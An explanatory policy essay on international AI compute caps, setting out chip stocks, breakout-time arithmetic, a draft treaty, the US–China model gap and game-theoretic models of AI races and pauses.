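# Why a compute-leading state might accept tighter caps than its rivals

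## What would count as a tighter cap?

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Developers with more chips can usually build more capable systems and serve more users, so some researchers have proposed that states limit compute by agreement, as they have limited battleships and nuclear missiles. No states are publicly known to have signed such an agreement. It would most restrict the state with the most chips, which is currently the United States. China is a distant second. In this section, "the leader" means the state with the most chips and "the follower" means its nearest rival.

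A tighter cap is an obligation that requires the leader to give up more than its rivals. Negotiators could write it in several ways, some of which look equal on paper.

### What a limit can restrict

An AI chip does a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work in a modern AI model. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Much the same hardware can do both, which makes it harder to limit one while allowing the other.

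Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, uses 16-bit arithmetic instead, in which one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second. A chip can compare better with the H100 in one format than in the other, so two states with different chips would have reason to argue about which format to use.

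Chips suit this sort of agreement because they are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that states can place checkable controls on chips more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. The small number of chip manufacturers also helps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines this requires, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million chips to an owning company, and that satellites reliably find sites of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents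 but may miss smaller ones.

A cap can limit how many chips a state and its companies own, or it can let them keep their chips but limit how they use them. A limit on use might set a maximum size for any training run, restrict the share of the chip stock used for research and training, or confine large groups of chips to listed sites that inspectors can enter.

Under a limit on chip ownership, a state that scrapped chips to slow AI development would also scrap many that had little to do with it. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Google and Meta account for a good part of the rest, and they use some of theirs to rank adverts and videos. Limits on use could spare those chips but are harder to check. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could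 not yet verify rules about computations inside data centres, and thought that about five years of serious effort would make it possible.

### Who has the chips

The latest estimate of national shares, published in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* on 27 October 2026, is that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American lead seems to be growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

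These shares describe where chips are, not who owns or uses them. Chinese companies rent a lot of compute in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. A US rule of 16 November, which requires licences for supplying overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms, may reduce this. Customs-based figures also include only some smuggled chips, at best. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. American cloud companies also own data centres in other countries, and a count by location assigns those chips to the host country.

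The seven-to-one ratio counts compute by location, so it would narrow if negotiators counted by user, though it is hard to tell by how much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented and smuggled chips, but expressed confidence only in the order of magnitude. Any absolute number also goes out of date quickly, because new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

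### Four kinds of unequal obligation

A ceiling is the most compute a state may keep or use, and a cut is how far the state must come down to reach it. When two states start with very different amounts of compute, the same ceiling can require very different cuts, and the same proportional cut leaves them with very different ceilings.

To compare the possibilities it helps to have a measure of what each state could still do if it cheated. Breakout time is the time a state would need, after starting to violate an agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. (Whether the other parties could detect the violation and answer it in that time is a separate matter.) If the forbidden capability comes from one very large training run, a first estimate is:

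breakout time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

This example uses invented chip stocks of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents for the leader and 100,000 for the follower. The forbidden run takes 5×10^26 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025 according to outside estimates. Each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Using its whole stock, the leader does 4×10^20 operations a second and finishes in 1.25 million seconds, or 14 days, while the follower needs 145 days.

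| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| Common ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 145 days | 145 days |
| Equal cut of 50% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| Lower ceiling for the leader | 50,000 | 100,000 | 289 days | 145 days |
| Stricter conditions of use for the leader, no cut | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 14 days | 145 days |

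The common ceiling sets the same limit for both states, but the leader gives up 900,000 chips and loses its whole advantage in chips, while the follower gives up none. With a ceiling of 50,000, the follower would give up half its stock and the leader 95%, and both breakout times would lengthen to 289 days.

Equal percentage cuts also take far more chips from the leader, 500,000 against 50,000 in the table. But the leader still has ten times as many as the follower, and the gap in breakout times widens from about 130 days to about 260. A follower that cares about breakout time could reasonably call this a bad deal, even though the leader scrapped ten chips for every one the follower did. Some American writers already think about chips in ratios, though when discussing export controls. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that Washington set its chip exports to keep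 an advantage of around eight or nine to one.

A lower ceiling for the leader reverses the two states' order in compute. This is the most demanding version of a tighter cap, and a leader seems unlikely to agree to it without some other advantage, such as better models or the ability to make replacement chips faster.

Conditions of use leave the leader's chips in place, so the last row of the table looks as if nothing had changed. Suppose the leader may use only a tenth of its chips for training, under inspection, while the follower faces no such rule. While the leader complies, its largest project can be no larger than the follower's. If it expels the inspectors, it can train the forbidden model in 14 days. The leader gives up secrecy and freedom of action but keeps its chips and most of the income from them, and the follower gets a weaker assurance than a cut in the leader's chips would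 provide.

The formula assumes that a state can put all its chips to work on a single run at once, which gives absurd results for large stocks. With some 14 million chips, roughly the American share of all those sold by the end of 2025, the run would take a day. The formula also ignores better algorithms, a more serious omission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a follower with 100,000 chips would need 48 days after one year and 16 days after two, without buying more chips, so a fixed ceiling loosens by itself. Growing stocks have a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development and shows that breakout capacity rises with installed compute while the visible gap between the two states' models stays the same.

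Hidden chips matter more when the ceiling is lower. An extra 50,000 hidden chips would shorten the breakout time of a state with 1,000,000 chips by less than a day. They would halve the breakout time of a state that had declared 50,000, from 289 days to 145. A leader that agrees to a low common ceiling therefore has more reason to worry about hidden chips than it does today.

Both states already have models to build on, and a state with a strong model can train it further with far fewer operations than it would need to build a new one. Counting chips alone therefore probably understates how close the leader is to the forbidden capability.

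### A uniform rule that binds unequally

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, shows how this might look in a treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. They write that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

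The United States and China would lead the coalition, and all parties would accept the same limits on training:

- a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations;
- for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, advance reporting and the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors on the spot, either of whom could refuse;
- a ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 operations.

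Smaller runs would need no permission. An international technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

The draft would give each party 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. It sets no national quota of chips. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and the draft is the only one that consolidates chips in this way.

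The low figure of 16 comes from similar arithmetic. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not easily train a forbidden model. But at the rate used in the illustration, a national stock of 100,000 chips would pass the 10^24 threshold in seven hours, and 1,000,000 chips would pass it in about 42 minutes. No plausible limit on chip ownership could enforce a threshold that low, and the draft relies on monitoring what the chips are used for.

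None of these clauses applies only to the United States, but together they would demand more of it than of China. A developer whose training runs use 5×10^26 operations would have to shrink them by a factor of 500. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, took about 3×10^24, so its developer would have had to shrink that run by a factor of three. Chinese runs have probably grown since, which would narrow the difference. This is a common ceiling that requires a deeper cut from the leader, applied to training runs instead of chips. Consolidation would also require more of the United States, which on Epoch AI's figures would have to open about seven times as much computing power to inspection as China. The approval rules would be the same for both states, but the one with more large projects would have more of them waiting for a rival's approval.

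Scher and colleagues list among their proposal's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But Americans could go on running the models they already have, and Chinese developers could not lawfully overtake them with larger training runs. American companies would also still have most of the world's chips for serving customers. The United States would lose the use of those chips to build better models, which is the main way it could stay ahead. The draft also allows the two governments to limit yearly chip production. A limit that permitted little more than replacement would tend to preserve the present ratio of American to Chinese chips.

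A stricter treaty would destroy the chips. The authors consider the objection that leaving them in place would let a state break out of the treaty too quickly, and they accept that a state without both its chips and its chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they prefer to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on monitoring and enforcement. The difference is large for the leading state, because more than two-thirds of the computing power destroyed under such a treaty would be in the United States.

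## What would the leader give up, and would waiting bring better terms?

What the leader would give up under a cap depends on what it uses its chips for. AI Frontiers lists three benefits of the American compute advantage: more research, more customers for American AI products, and more influence over how the world develops AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, adds military and intelligence uses and a head start with each new generation of models. A cap on the number of chips could reduce all five benefits, while limits on training or research would barely affect some of them.

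### What the chips are worth

| Benefit of the lead | Cap on chip stock | Cap on training runs | Cap on research use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier frontier models | Reduces it | Reduces it most directly | Reduces it gradually |
| Faster research | Reduces it | Small experiments continue | Reduces it most directly |
| Revenue from users | Reduces it at once | Little effect until rivals catch up | May raise it at first, by freeing chips |
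| Military and intelligence use | Reduces it if government chips count | Present uses continue, new ones come later | Present uses continue, new ones come later |
| Bargaining leverage | Reduces it until the leader can replace the chips | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |

A common ceiling on training would let the follower catch up, and the leader would lose its head start in using frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic's example of this advantage is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and can combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

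Research needs a lot of compute because developers test many ideas in smaller runs before they commit to a large one. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, leading AI companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve customers. A limit on research would therefore free many chips for other work. IFP suggests that if automated AI research becomes too dangerous, companies would move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work and new uses of AI.

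A limit on training would reduce revenue slowly. American companies could keep selling their existing models, but they would probably lose customers as Chinese models caught up. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could also keep using existing models, though they would wait longer for new capabilities, which Anthropic expects governments to deploy within weeks. AI Frontiers points out that large numbers of older chips could also power military systems and intelligence analysis.

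It is harder to say how much leverage the leader would give up. Any agreement uses up some of it, because the leader trades away part of what it had to offer. If the follower cheats, a leader that only limited its use of chips can resume using them, but one that scrapped its chips must replace them first.

### How far ahead the United States is

In 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from a couple of weeks to about nine months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and compares when each country's models reached a given score. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. It used nine tests in five fields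 and kept two of them private so that no model could have trained on the answers.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some commentators concluded that China had closed the gap with American AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

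Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* confirms the coding result but reports a score of only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. A joint British and American government evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter more for military and intelligence use than web design does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

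In October Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, also put the American lead at about six months, according to *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). By late November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent chips abroad and to learn from American models. A lead of six or seven months seems a fair summary, and the claims of parity relied on too few tests.

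Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure a gap between models that appear only every few months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods, which can give different answers from the same data. Suppose an American model scores 150 in January, another scores 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model and three months if measured from the July one. A line drawn between the two American models reaches 155 in April, which makes the gap six months.

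Release dates can also mislead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but a percentage does not show how long the follower would need to close the gap. Epoch AI also reports a gap of four months since January 2026, but this is between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep closed. People can easily mistake it for the national gap because many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

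### Why so many chips buy so few months

Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a state with far more chips is only a few steps ahead. IFP has estimated what this means in months. In ChinaTalk's account, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, and past trends suggest that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth about three and a quarter months:

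lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

This formula is a simplification based on one estimate, but it shows how slowly the lead grows as the ratio rises. A ratio of two gives a lead of about three months, and a ratio of 100 gives about 22 months.

The actual gap is about half the 13 months because Chinese developers learn from American ones. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. IFP estimates that Chinese companies make up about six and a half months this way, though the evidence for that figure is thin. Followers can also copy proven techniques, buy specialised training data once it gets cheaper, read published research, or steal models.

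American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning, and it says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a model's actions while writing code are still visible, so Chinese developers can train on them and check the results by running the code.

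A cap might shrink the leader's advantage less than the number of chips it gives up suggests. If the top American companies gave up half their compute and the Chinese ones gave up none, the ratio would fall from 16 to eight. By the formula, the American companies would lose about three months of their 13-month lead before drafting, and perhaps half that after it. Equal percentage cuts would leave the ratio at 16. They might also lengthen the lead in months, because the follower closes the gap partly through general growth in compute. The estimate implies that compute and better methods together improve about thirteenfold a year. If a freeze on chips reduced that to threefold, a 16-fold advantage would take about 30 months to close instead of 13, again before drafting. A common ceiling would reduce the ratio to one and leave the leader with only its better methods and existing models.

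ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could limit its companies' compute and lose only part of its lead. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, the gap might not change much. These are forecasts, and no government has tried such a policy on this scale.

Each month of lead may also come to matter more. Mowshowitz writes that the gap is shorter than before "but the months are denser now". If AI systems take over most AI research, a six-month lead could mean a much larger difference in capability than it does now. The evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest faster progress with its recent models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

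### How long the chip lead could last

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to ship 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output in H100 equivalents would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range.

High-bandwidth memory is the scarcest component, so Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in large quantities. About 510,000 more depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and the remaining 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile this year. If it then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through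 2028. Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), Chris McGuire reached a similar result from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations and defends export controls, multiplied the performance of each planned chip by the number he thought each company could make. Even when he assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips in 2025 as the highest public estimates, he put their combined performance at 5% of Nvidia's that year, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

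Some estimates of Chinese capacity are higher. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced production lines for them. A die is a bare piece of silicon that needs memory to become a working AI chip. Bloomberg's sources said in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, while Epoch AI allows for 430,000. National output is also higher than Huawei's share because other Chinese companies design chips, but none of this brings China close to American levels this decade.

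But China can get chips without making them. IFP estimates that the American advantage is 50 to 100 times in chip production but only about 10 times in the compute each country can use. China smuggles and rents chips, buys some American ones legally, and may get others from foreign factories through intermediaries. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s, a powerful older chip, in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. American export policy could therefore shrink the lead much faster than Chinese factories could.

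A leader that can replace its chips quickly loses less by scrapping them. In the earlier example, a common ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents required the leader to give up 900,000. At the production rates above, Nvidia makes that many in about two weeks, while Huawei needs about a year. The United States could not count on all of Nvidia's output, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and customers around the world buy them. Even so, a follower would have good reason to ask for a limit on production as well.

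### The case for extending the lead first

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States should increase its lead before it seeks much from China. It wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and act against distillation. It thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. American companies would feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and the United States would have more influence over Chinese safety practices. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best when the American lead is large.

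IFP makes a similar case but puts more emphasis on time. It expected Chinese organisations to be able to use models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare its defences. A longer lead would allow more time for this work and make it easier for American companies to move compute from automated AI research to safety and security. IFP thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case.

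Another reason to wait is that inspectors do not yet have the tools they would need. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. IFP wants the United States to develop these tools and discuss them with China while extending its lead. Governments could then agree on limits for the most dangerous research without shutting down whole data centres.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from many of these measures. But IFP sells no models and recommends similar measures, so commercial interest does not fully explain the position. The larger figures look optimistic. By the formula above, even a hundredfold compute advantage gives a lead of only about 22 months if Chinese developers learn nothing from American ones. If drafting still lets them close half that gap, the lead is about 11 months. To hold a two-year lead, the United States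 would need to tighten chip controls, end drafting almost completely, and protect its models from theft. IFP says well-resourced states can currently steal them.

A larger lead also creates a political problem, because it gives the follower more reason to accept the leader's terms but the leader less reason to offer any. A United States two years ahead might be able to get excellent terms but not want a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed this problem with a critic of *AI 2040*, the project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI. The critic doubted that China would see an eight-month lead as a threat, since China is ahead in many other industries. Kokotajlo agreed that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but said it would make American interest more likely. He added that the side losing ground generally has the stronger motive to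 make a deal.

### The case for bargaining early

The argument for early talks depends partly on whether the lead is growing.

If the leader's compute lead is widening, it can expect better terms next year. The follower should be willing to make some concessions to sign now, before its terms get worse, so the leader may be able to get some of those better terms without waiting.

If its lead is stable, the leader won't gain bargaining power by waiting a year. It might still wait for better inspection tools or clearer evidence of danger, but in the meantime both states would keep building more powerful systems, risking accidents, theft and conflict.

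If the lead is shrinking, the leader's bargaining position is strongest now, and it should seek a deal soon. But the follower would gain by stalling, so the leader might have to offer it something extra to sign early.

The lead in chip production is likely to widen for several years if export controls hold, but the gap between models has grown and shrunk since 2023 without a clear trend. It seemed to shrink in July 2026 and to grow again by November. For bargaining purposes, the lead in capability looks closer to stable than to growing or shrinking.

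The two governments may also disagree about the trend. If Washington expects chip controls to hold China back and Beijing expects to catch up, each will think it can get better terms later. Both will then prefer to wait, even though at least one of them is wrong.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a deal is worth 60 to the leader now and would be worth 70 in a year, on a scale where losing everything is worth zero. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance of losing everything during the year, waiting is worth 70 × (1 − p) on average, so it beats accepting now only if p is below 1 − 60/70, or about 14%.

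| Assumption | Deal now | Deal in a year | Waiting pays if the chance of loss is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead widens a little | 60 | 70 | 14% |
| Lead widens a lot | 60 | 90 | 33% |
| Lead is stable | 60 | 60 | Never pays |
| Lead shrinks | 60 | 50 | Never pays |
| Lead widens a little, but there is a 10% chance that the follower no longer wants a deal | 60 | 70 | 5% |
| Lead widens a little, and the leader gains 5 from its freedom during the year | 60 | 70 | 21% |
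| Lead widens a little, and the loss leaves the leader with 30 instead of zero | 60 | 70 | 25% |

In the fifth row, the leader gets nothing if the follower walks away, and even a small chance of that removes most of the case for waiting. The last row could describe the theft of a leading model, which might wipe out the American lead without causing a catastrophe.

A longer wait is justified only by a larger gain. If the deal would be worth 90 after two years, the leader can accept up to a 33% chance of loss over the whole period, or about 18% a year. Anthropic's plan runs to 2028, so anyone who supports it on these grounds should be able to say how much better the terms would be by then and how dangerous the years in between would be.

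The example also assumes that signing now removes the danger for that year, but real agreements would remove only part of it. If the deal left a 10% chance of losing everything, signing now would be worth 54 instead of 60, and waiting would be better at any risk below about 23%. The leader therefore has less reason to hurry into a weak agreement than a strong one.

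## What does the leader gain if the race slows?

A state that slows its AI development gives up part of its lead, but it may also escape two dangers. Its own developers, hurrying to stay in front, might build a system they cannot control. Or a rival might fear what the leader would do with such a system, and sabotage or attack the leader to stop it. A larger lead reduces the first danger because the leader has less need to hurry, but it increases the second because rivals have more to fear.

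### Why racers cut corners

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work or delays because a rival may get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

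A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower could still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning this way would be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader can take precautions only up to the point where these are equal:

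s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

In the model, the leader has more to gain from a deal than the follower does. If both teams in the first example could bind themselves to complete safety, the leader would still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. But a leader whose lead already matches the enmity would gain nothing, because it can be safe without a deal.

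A deal that shrinks the lead and then collapses would leave the leader worse off than before. If the lead fell from 0.3 to 0.1 during the agreement, the leader's safety level in the race that followed would be 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would double to 80%.

In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and their capabilities can fall anywhere in a range twice as wide as the safety scale. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. Teams that find they are nearly level cut their precautions. Inspections under an AI agreement could reveal such a near tie, though the teams in this model choose only once and cannot make an agreement or respond to a violation.

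### When the leader would rather pause

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

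Each of two states either races or pauses. A pause brings complete safety, while racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. When both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here e is about 2.718, Δ is the leader's advantage, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The chance is 50% when Δ is zero, 73% when Δ equals σ, and 95% when Δ is three times σ.

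Each state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, and −C for a catastrophe. W measures the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing when W = 1 and does as well as the winner when W = 0.

A state that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. With Δ = σ and B = 0.15, this raises the leader's chance from about 73% to 76%. The leader would be accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe to gain three percentage points, and here the model has both states pausing even if a catastrophe is no worse than defeat. But B = 0.15 implies a σ of 1, far more uncertainty than Roussel and colleagues use in their own illustrations. At their σ values of 0.2 and 0.1, racing alone raises the leader's chance from 73% to 85% and 92% respectively, a much stronger incentive to race.

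If the follower pauses, the leader prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1

If the follower races, the leader still prefers to pause when

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1

The follower's conditions are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. Since P is larger, the follower must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop. The leader would probably win a safe contest anyway, so it gains less by cutting corners.

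With W = 1 and both σ and Δ at 0.1, the leader matches a pause once C is above about 0.4, and pauses whatever the follower does once C is above 4.3. The follower's thresholds are 2.8 and 13.4. If C is 2, both states race, because the follower would take advantage of a pause. If C is 3, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. If C is 5, the leader pauses regardless and the follower joins it. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 lowers the follower's first threshold to about 1.7, so it would match a pause even at C = 2.

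The table gives the leader's expected payoff for a small and a large lead, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. Roussel and colleagues assume that a mutual pause leaves the lead intact. The last row instead sets the lead to zero, because a common ceiling might eliminate it.

| Outcome | Small lead (Δ = 0.1) | Large lead (Δ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.51 | 0.54 |
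| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Both pause, lead intact | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Both pause, lead gone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A leader with a small lead would do better in a mutual pause than in a race, even if the pause erased its lead. A leader with a large lead would not give up that lead for a mutual pause, because it can pause alone, let the follower keep racing, and still have an 82% chance of winning. It would still prefer that the follower paused too.

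These results depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys in which researchers gave widely different answers, and C depends on how a government compares catastrophe with defeat. They argue that fear of catastrophe is growing, citing polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. This evidence suggests more concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still prefer racing to losing. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium.

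### Getting ahead of safety, then waiting

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI and can change their speed at any time, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and the risk can grow with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, each unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

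In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pauses. The follower keeps racing until it draws level. Once safety research has caught up as well, both firms advance at its speed. (A leader that is exactly level with safety may instead slow to safety's speed straight away and let the follower catch up.)

The firms cannot sustain this restraint if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would give endless racing the same value as the model's changing risk does. Above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed (g = 0.9),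 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger makes restraint worthwhile.

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly in front. If the follower will slow down once it catches up, the leader does well to wait for it. If the follower will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of only about 1.5%.

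In this model the leader gives up its lead for safety, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it keeps its lead during a mutual pause. If safety research is far behind, the leader refuses this trade and races forever, because the wait would be long and dangerous and would mean giving up too much growth. Of the three models, this one comes closest to a cap under which the leader gives up more than the follower.

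Firms are harder to restrain when they can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's work only after six months, and safety requires working at half speed. A firm that secretly works at full speed for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. American companies keep their best models in-house for months, so Chinese inspectors would need to see more than released products.

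Information helps in the newer model because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot. An agreement with continuing inspections looks more like the newer model, but if it broke down while the two states were nearly level, the older model's warning would apply again.

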